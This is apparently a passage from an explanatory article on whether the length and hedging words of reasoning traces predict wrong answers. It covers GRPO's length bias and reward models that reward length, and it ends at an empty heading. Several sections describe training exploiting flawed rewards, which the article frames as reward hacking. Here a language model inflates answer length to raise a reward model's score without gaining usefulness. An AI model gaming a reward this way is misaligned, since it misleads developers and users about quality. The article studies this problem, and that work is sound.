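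$$e_i = R(h_i) - \big(a + b\,R(w_i)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. Take the five traces from the earlier AUROC example and add invented hedge counts:

| Words | Length rank | Hedges | Hedge rank | Predicted hedge rank | Adjusted score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Right |
| 600 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | −1.1 | Right |
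| 900 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | Wrong |
| 1,500 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | Right |
| 2,000 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | Wrong |

The raw counts put five of the six pairs in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.83, the same as length. The adjusted scores put three of the six in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.5. The hedges seemed to predict errors only because the longer traces had more hedges.

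A simpler adjustment is to divide the number of hedges by the number of words. In Althoubi's data this lowered the AUROC from about 0.81 to 0.611, so the two methods don't give exactly the same result. Division assumes that hedges increase in proportion to length. If a model starts every trace with a hedge or two, short traces will have the highest rates even though they contain no unusual doubt.

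Adjusting the ranks can also mislead. For Gemma-3-12B, the hedge count scored 0.467 before adjustment and 0.148 after it. The drop probably occurs because this model rarely hedges, not because unusually frequent hedging is an excellent sign of a right answer. If most traces have no hedges, subtracting the rank predicted from length leaves little except length in reverse. Length alone scored 0.893 for this model, so length in reverse would score 0.107, close to the adjusted hedge score. Qwen3-8B's result should be more reliable because its traces are much longer and probably contain plenty of hedges.

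The 0.474 is uncertain because Qwen3-8B solved about 96% of its attempts on MATH-500, leaving about 170 wrong ones, most of them from only 25 problems. The safest reading is that the hedge count added little or no information beyond length there, not that hedging was a sign of a right answer.

Devic and colleagues had already found that counting a few words works about as well as measuring length. They counted "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or" in the traces of their four larger reasoning models. With two different prompts, the average AUROC of this count was always within 0.02 of the AUROC for length. This may be because a word as common as "or" appears more times in almost any text as the text gets longer.

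Devic and colleagues think that words like "maybe" appear where a model could easily have continued in another direction, and that these points of uncertainty help explain why length is a sign of a wrong answer. Althoubi thinks the word counts work because they measure length. In most of Devic and colleagues' data, the count of such words had a rank correlation above 0.8 with length, but a correlation can't show which explanation is right. Either measure adds almost nothing to the other. For one of their reasoning models, a count of the 50 most uncertain words scored 0.738, and adding length raised this only to 0.739.

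### Signals that may remain

Wang, who compared people and models on visual puzzles, also examined the words in the models' traces. Wang fitted this regression for each of several features:

$$\text{feature} = \beta \times \text{correct} + \delta \log(\text{words}) + \text{model baseline} + \text{problem baseline} + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta$ means the same as in the earlier regression on length, except that it now compares right and wrong traces of the same length. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters. On the relational reasoning problems (Cortes), the share of text made up of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces.

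Neither result carried over clearly to the other task. The difference in hedging on Cortes was too uncertain to interpret, and on the visual puzzles right traces were, if anything, slightly more repetitive than wrong ones. Phrases that openly take something back, such as "scratch that", did not clearly distinguish right traces from wrong ones on either task.

Wang's finding on hedges is compatible with Althoubi's because the tasks differ, and because a real difference between two averages can be far too small to show whether an individual trace's answer is right or wrong. Judging how well the adjusted hedge count separates right answers from wrong ones would require its AUROC, since a low p-value is only evidence that the difference in averages isn't due to chance.

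*SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses a hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares the number of hedges in a trace with the number of times the model explicitly checks its work. The rationale is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to resolve it. The ratio also reduces the effect of length, because both counts tend to increase as a trace gets longer. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the full score had an average AUROC of 0.79, the highest of the methods compared.

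About a quarter of the 5,455 traces (1,384) contained no hedges, and 1,330 of these, or 96.1%, had right answers. The researchers checked the 54 wrong ones by hand and attributed only eight to real failures by the model. They attributed the others to bad answer keys, formatting problems or ambiguous questions, and raised their estimate of accuracy to 99.4%. This check could only raise the estimate, because rechecking answers marked wrong can't reveal wrong answers that the grader marked right.

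Length could also explain part of the 96.1%. Suppose a model hedges at random, once every 200 words on average. A 200-word trace then has a 37% chance of containing no hedges, and a 1,000-word trace has less than a 1% chance. A rule that accepts only traces without hedges therefore mostly accepts short ones, which tend to come from easier problems. Consistent with this, models that show only a summary had no hedges in 35.4% of traces, compared with 17.7% for models that show everything. One could test whether the hedges matter by accepting the shortest quarter of traces instead and checking how many are right.

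Vanhoyweghen and colleagues searched for telltale words without choosing candidates in advance. For each word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model on each benchmark, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the average accuracy. "Complexity" had the lowest average ratio at 0.59, followed by "guess" at 0.67, "stuck" at 0.70 and "hard" at 0.72.

A rule that marked an answer wrong if any of five such words appeared in the trace predicted wrong answers better than the models' own stated confidence did. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.305 with the actual grades on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for predictions based on stated confidence.

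These ratios aren't adjusted for length, and a longer trace is more likely to contain any given word at least once. If a word occurs once every 5,000 words on average, a 1,000-word trace has an 18% chance of including it and a 5,000-word trace has a 63% chance. On Omni-MATH, where longer traces reach wrong answers more often, even a word unrelated to errors could look like a sign of a wrong answer.

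Length can't easily explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was unrelated to accuracy. "Complexity" had ratios of 0.61 and 0.54 for the two models there, both clearly below 1. But the word may partly indicate the subject, since it is a standard term in computer science, where both models did worse than average. Subject may also explain why the longer list of 25 warning words includes "combination", "positions" and "four". These words suggest counting and arrangement problems, which belong to discrete mathematics, the weakest area for both models on Omni-MATH.

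Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also trained a small neural network on one benchmark and tested it on the other. The 25 words transferred best, and adding trace length made the results worse. But the researchers had picked those words because they were associated with errors on both benchmarks, so the second benchmark wasn't a fully independent test. A convincing test would use the same list on a third benchmark and compare traces of similar length on the same problem.

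### Vocabulary variety has no stable direction

Wang fitted the same regression to the type-token ratio. Right answers had a slightly lower ratio than wrong ones on the visual puzzles, by 0.004, but a higher ratio on Cortes, by 0.041. A user who learned from Cortes that varied vocabulary is a good sign would be wrong to apply that to the visual puzzles.

The Cortes result comes from only between 30 and 48 errors across all six models. A few traces that kept repeating the same reasoning could produce much of the difference. The result remained significant after Wang's correction for running eight tests, but the sample is still small.

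The visual puzzles produced more than 1,300 errors, but the difference in type-token ratio is tiny and may still come from length. The regression assumes that the ratio falls in a straight line as the logarithm of length increases, but under Heaps' law it follows a curve. With the constants used earlier, the ratio is 0.63 at 1,000 words, 0.36 at 4,000 and 0.21 at 16,000. A straight line through the first and last values predicts 0.42 at 4,000 words, which is too high by 0.06, or about 15 times the difference Wang found. MATTR or HD-D would have been a better measure.

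### When training changes how often a model hedges

The users' two sets of traces come from before and after a possible change in the model. Training can greatly change how often a model expresses doubt without a corresponding change in accuracy.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks and used GPT-4o to label each trace for nine kinds of behavior. Expressions of uncertainty were three to seven times as common in the reasoning models, appearing in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models.

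Traces that expressed uncertainty were correct less often than traces that didn't, by 13.9 percentage points for text models and 16.1 points for models that also read images. Yet the reasoning models expressed far more uncertainty than the ordinary ones and were more accurate on four of the six benchmarks, so choosing the kind of model that hedged less would usually have meant choosing the less accurate one.

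Some of those 13.9 points come from difficulty, since models express more doubt on hard problems. To remove this effect, Nyandwi and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared attempts at the same problem. The ordinary version's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower when it expressed uncertainty. For the reasoning version, the difference was only 0.6 points, so its hedges were almost useless for predicting whether an attempt would succeed.

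Self-correction also became more common with reasoning training, but the reasoning version was 26.7 points more accurate on the same problem when it corrected itself than when it didn't. Counting "wait" and "maybe" together could therefore combine a helpful behavior with an uninformative one.

These labels come from GPT-4o, which read each trace, and not from word counts. Other AI judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which traces expressed uncertainty. But GPT-4o was also given the correct answer, which makes some of the other results hard to trust. Traces it labeled as having well-calibrated confidence were right 99.6% of the time, and the rest 20.0%. A judge given the correct answer is probably less likely to label a model's confidence in a wrong answer as well calibrated.

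Most of these comparisons involve finished models that may differ in several ways. Two versions of Olmo-3 are easier to compare because they started from the same base model and differed in the example answers used to train them. The version trained on reasoning examples expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its traces, and the other in 1.0%. This difference appeared before either version went through reinforcement learning, so changing the training examples may be enough to alter how often a model hedges.

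If hedges had become half as common in the users' traces, that would therefore say little about whether the model got better or worse.

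## Checking whether the training objective changed the length

Training can change the length of a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with how well it reasons. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's January 2025 training run, whose responses grew much longer as its accuracy rose. *DeepSeek-R1* explains the growth as the model naturally learning to solve problems "with more thinking time". Critics soon found that the arithmetic of the training method can favor longer wrong answers, which may also have caused the growth.

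### How GRPO turns grades into updates

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers (16 for R1-Zero).
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the answer's advantage, which is positive for answers that beat the group's average and negative for the rest.
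5. It applies the advantage to every token in the answer and averages over the answer's tokens. The update makes tokens with a positive weight more likely and tokens with a negative weight less likely.

If answer $i$ has score $r_i$ and $|o_i|$ tokens, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \text{weight of each token} = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

The full formula also limits how far one update can move the model, which doesn't matter here.

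Suppose eight of the 16 answers are right. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Answer | Weight per token at 500 tokens | Weight per token at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short right answers more than long ones. This bias comes entirely from the averaging in step 5, since the score doesn't depend on length. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so an unbiased update would apply the full advantage to every token.

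The division in step 4 adds a bias toward questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The sum of the absolute values of a group's advantages measures how much the group counts. By this measure, a group with one right answer in 16 counts for 48% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 23% without the division.

### What happened without the length bias

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified both biases and proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of each answer's length. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and tested it on five benchmarks.

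With both methods, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this later growth. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and reasoning performance didn't decline. The theory predicts no such shortening for right answers, because the division had favored short ones. Liu and colleagues show the results as curves and give no number for how much growth remained, so their experiment doesn't establish what share of the growth came from the bias.

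They also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with the base model it started from, on 500 mathematics questions, leaving out unfinished answers:

| Average length in characters | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, although the bias should have favored shorter right answers. Some of the increase for right answers must come from harder questions that the base model got wrong and R1-Zero got right. But R1-Zero's right answers are nearly five times as long as even the base model's wrong ones, so this shift can't by itself explain the increase. The bias could still have contributed, since a model has no advance signal of which answers will be wrong, and a tendency to write longer answers may spread to all of them.

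It is also unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't divide by its length. The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same formula. If DeepSeek's code matched the formula, the bias explains none of R1-Zero's growth in length. That growth may well have been mostly useful working, but the bias remains a serious concern for the many smaller projects that copied the training method with other code.

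Longer answers could also have been more accurate because they contained more self-checking. Liu and colleagues tested this by sampling 100 answers per question from R1-Zero and comparing those that contained self-checking with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-checking were no more accurate.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make the strongest case that the growth in length comes from wrong answers. They trained another small Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and tested it repeatedly on the same puzzles. Right answers became steadily more common but only slightly longer on average. Wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth was mainly a side effect of the training formula and had been mistaken for better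 reasoning.

Their data support this for Countdown. But as the model improved, more of the puzzles it still failed were hard ones, so the average wrong answer could have become longer even if its answer to each puzzle stayed the same length. In a second model, trained only on its own right answers, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length. That suggests the hard puzzles aren't the whole explanation, although this model also solved fewer puzzles (54%, against 71% with GRPO), so its failures would have included easier ones. The experiment also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, far below the length at which R1-Zero worked.

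Two other comparisons agree but add little evidence. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212, but the comparison used only 100 school mathematics problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked answer lengths during training and found that a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones under GRPO. This gap doesn't prove the bias, since length also predicted errors in models without reasoning training.

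### Hard training questions make answers longer

The choice of training questions can change length even when the formula stays the same. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) sorted geometry problems by how often Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, solved them in eight attempts. Training only on problems it solved at most a quarter of the time made its answers much longer and barely more accurate. Training only on problems it solved at least three quarters of the time made its answers shorter and more accurate, so judging progress by length would have favored the worse training set.

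Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the division by length. Hard problems yield more wrong answers, and GRPO penalizes each token less when a wrong answer is long. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar argument but describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The arithmetic supports this. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the right and wrong answers each total about 6.9 in absolute value. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

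So the bias may not be the main reason that hard problems lengthen answers. Hard problems also tend to need more steps, and a model trained on them could learn to write more for that reason alone. Training on the same problems with Dr. GRPO would help separate the two explanations.

The same division can shorten answers under a different method. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, adjusts the probability of whole answers and ignores many more tokens than GRPO does when an update would move the model too far. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, this makes right answers dominate the updates, and responses tend to shrink because the division favors short right answers. Switching from GRPO to GSPO could therefore shorten traces even if the developer didn't intend it.

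Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, checked whether gains in accuracy depend on the length bias. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, with standard GRPO and again with the bias removed:

| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Standard GRPO | Length bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on right answers only | 34.0% | 33.7% |
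| Trained on wrong answers only | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The model had started at 28.8%, so most of the improvement survived the correction. This replication compares accuracy, not growth in length. However, limiting answers to 8,192 tokens reduced accuracy more for the model trained on wrong answers than for the one trained on right answers, both with the bias (5.3 points against 3.8) and without it (4.9 against 3.7). Learning from wrong answers may therefore lead to longer traces even without the bias, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and these differences are small.

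### Penalties that shorten traces

Developers can also shorten traces on purpose. Mu and colleagues added a length term to the reward of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained for reasoning. On problems that the model solved at least 75% of the time, correct answers earned extra reward if they were shorter than the average correct answer and lost some if they were longer. Combined with a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the length term cut the average answer on four mathematics benchmarks by 26%, from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, while accuracy stayed close to the original. The limit alone cut the average length by only 6%.

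The result depended on the settings. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward made answers 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. On MATH-500, answers became 40% shorter and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Mu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a point of accuracy on a separate set of problems. That is a sensible way to build a product, but it means accuracy held partly because they discarded versions that lost more. Training this way for more than 400 steps made performance worse.

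Xiao and colleagues went further with FAST, a method that rewards brief answers or detailed ones depending on the question. They compared it with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems:

| Problems | Original accuracy | Original tokens | FAST accuracy | FAST tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72.7% | 318 | 78.2% | 189 |
| Medium | 33.9% | 406 | 49.2% | 220 |
| Hard | 5.5% | 412 | 12.3% | 304 |

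The trained model wrote shorter traces and solved more problems at every level of difficulty. The shorter traces may not have caused the improvement, because FAST's training included problems from the same collection and changed other things besides length. Still, the table is a clear counterexample to the claim that a model must reason worse if its traces get shorter.

Rewarding length directly has also done little to raise accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues gave correct answers a simple bonus for being long or short, length changed a great deal but accuracy changed only a little. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a bonus for longer responses made them substantially longer while accuracy stayed roughly flat. The models in these studies were fairly small and read images, so text models working on long proofs might respond differently.

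### How to read a training curve

Average length can rise even if right answers stay the same length. In an invented example, a model starts with 30% right answers averaging 800 tokens and 70% wrong ones averaging 1,000, for an overall mean of 940. Later it has 70% right answers, still averaging 800 tokens, and 30% wrong ones averaging 2,500. The mean has risen 39% to 1,310, and accuracy has more than doubled. Someone who saw only the two averages would probably conclude that the model had learned to solve problems by thinking longer. Plotting right and wrong answers separately shows that only the wrong answers got longer.

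The accuracy and length curves also need to come from the same questions. In DeepSeek's well-known pair of graphs, the accuracy curve uses AIME 2024 and the length curve uses the training questions. Each training step drew 32 questions, so some of the change in length between steps could reflect which questions were drawn. Testing saved versions of the model on one fixed set of questions avoids this, and comparing them question by question also controls for difficulty.

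Checking the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, requires reading the code as well as the paper, because the two can differ. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula does not divide by answer length, and found that all five implementations divided by it. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group together. If a group consists of one answer of 500 tokens and another of 5,000, the advantage of every token in both answers is divided by 5,500. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that leave out length normalization. Removing it makes updates noisier, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so some developers may have good reason to keep it.

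Other terms in the objective can affect length. PPO usually penalizes the model at each token for drifting from an earlier version of itself. These penalties add up over a longer answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests this may keep responses from growing. The reward also needs checking, since a reward model may give higher scores to answers just because they are long.

Raising the token limit can suddenly increase response length. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both length and performance jumped at that point. Some answers that the old limit would have cut off could now finish, which raises length and performance before the model learns anything new. Training could then also reward solutions that needed the extra room. Testing the version saved just before the change under both limits would show how much of the jump came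 from the limit alone.

The users whose traces shrank from 2,000 words to 600 probably can't make most of these checks, because companies rarely publish the training curves or loss functions of their products. They can check the release notes for a new model version, a new token limit or a stated aim of using fewer tokens. A length penalty could plausibly explain part or all of the 70% drop, though that drop is much larger than the 26% reduction Mu and colleagues achieved with little loss of accuracy. Even if the users confirm that a penalty shortened the traces, they will need graded answers to tell whether accuracy fell.

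## Checking whether the feature was rewarded

Training can make a model's answers longer even when nobody intends to reward length. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people choose the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model can learn to give points for length itself. Training on those scores then makes the answers longer, and length stops being evidence of quality. This differs from GRPO's length bias, which can lengthen wrong answers even when the score ignores length.

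### From raters' choices to longer answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model $R$ then learns to score answers so that these choices become as likely as possible under the formula

$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should therefore win 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model is trained to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

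Raters can see at a glance which answer is longer, but checking which one is right takes work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

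A preference for longer answers may be perfectly reasonable at first. In an invented example, an answer of $L$ hundred tokens has a usefulness of $6L - L^2$, which peaks at 300 tokens. Raters score answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens accurately, and the reward model fits a straight line to their scores:

| Length in tokens | Usefulness | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 8 | 7.3 |
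| 300 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 600 | 0 | 15.3 |

The line is nearly right for the answers that the raters saw, and among them length is excellent evidence of quality. But a language model trained to raise the score will keep lengthening its answers past 300 tokens, and by 600 they are useless. Real reward models are more complicated than a straight line, and the penalty for drifting limits how much training can change the answers. The example still shows why testing a reward model on ordinary answers isn't enough, since training may produce answers unlike any that the raters saw.

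### Rewarding length and nothing else

In *A Long Way to Go* (October 2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues showed how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF a reward for length could reproduce. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies, one of them under instructions that made it worse.

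They first trained with an ordinary reward model for each set. Then they replaced it with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5, whatever it contains. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For another comparison, the researchers took eight answers from the untrained starting model and kept the longest.

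| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Wins over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over starting model, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

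A 50% win rate would mean no improvement. The length-only reward came within two points of the learned one in every setting, so most of the measured gains did not require a reward model that could recognize a good answer.

Simulated raters, a set of prompts to OpenAI models, decided the wins, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these raters may favor long answers. That bias can't fully explain the wins, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than those from the model trained with the length-only reward, but won less often. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to be more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the length-only model wrote longer answers on these two sets, but its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Rewarding length may therefore have improved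 the answers somewhat, as well as lengthening them.

The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores had average correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its preferences favored length the least. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the pairs on which the reward models gave confident predictions. The models scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the other answer was the preferred one.

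### What corrections to the reward have achieved

One remedy is to balance the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three sets. It worked very well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat those of the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length was still 0.62 after balancing.

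More recent corrections work better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares standard GRPO with a variant that rescales the rewards within each group of answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of chat questions, standard training doubled Qwen3-8B's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The variant raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, and across the models tested it improved scores about as much as standard training or more. The extra thousand tokens were evidently unnecessary for an improvement of that size. Greater length did not earn the variant its points, but other features of style may have earned some of them, because the benchmark relies on an automatic judge.

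Some reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by measuring how often each scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Some correct solutions were concise and others were verbose. The researchers then repeated the test with a correction meant to remove the influence of length:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise: before → after | Correct solution verbose: before → after |
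|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did well only when the correct solution was the verbose one, and after the correction it did slightly worse than chance, so its accuracy had apparently come entirely from favoring longer solutions. The other four models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The correction recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of the four without hurting them on concise solutions, which points to a bias against length rather than long solutions being harder to score.

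So even someone who knows that a developer used a reward model can't assume that it lengthened the text. Training against a reward model like AllenAI-Llama-8B could shorten a model's solutions to math problems, including correct ones. If the developer's reward model scored the traces and had a similar bias, it could have caused the drop from 2,000 words to 600.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for a single feature shifts the pressure of training to other features. If longer responses no longer score higher, responses with headings or a warmer tone might. A flat length curve therefore doesn't prove that training left the style unchanged.

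### Rankings that control for length and style

A developer can also reward a feature without a reward model, by releasing whichever version of a model does best in a public ranking. Two of the best-known rankings include adjustments meant to remove the advantage long answers had.

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Models could raise their win rate just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that *RainbowPO* (2024) summarizes. For each model, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

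$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + c_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's strength, $\Delta$ is how many tokens longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $c_x$ is a term for instruction $x$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

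Suppose $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.5 and $c_x$ is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted win probability of $\sigma(0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.76)$, or 62%. At equal length the probability is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%, so most of this model's apparent lead came from its longer answers.

According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than people do. It doesn't prove that the corrected ranking measures quality alone, because voters on Chatbot Arena also favor long answers.

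LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, estimated by how much. On the site, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The ranking comes from a regression that gives each model a strength $\beta$, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The four features $z$ compare two answers by length and by the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, put on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

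Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three formatting features had one above 0.031. If the common scale is the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That is a modest advantage in any one vote, but it was enough to rearrange the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
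|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. Controlling for formatting alone moved some models more than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients were small. Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list term picks up part of the effect of length.

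### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said in the launch announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena. Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

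LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

To test whether tone had mattered too, LMArena's Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and a five-point sentiment scale to the style regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* With these controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. Emoji count made almost no difference, so the experimental Maverick's emojis probably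 won it few votes by themselves.

Style may not explain the whole gap between the two Mavericks, because tuning a model for conversation could also change what it says. But the high score was poor evidence about the model that Meta released.

### When detail does help the reader

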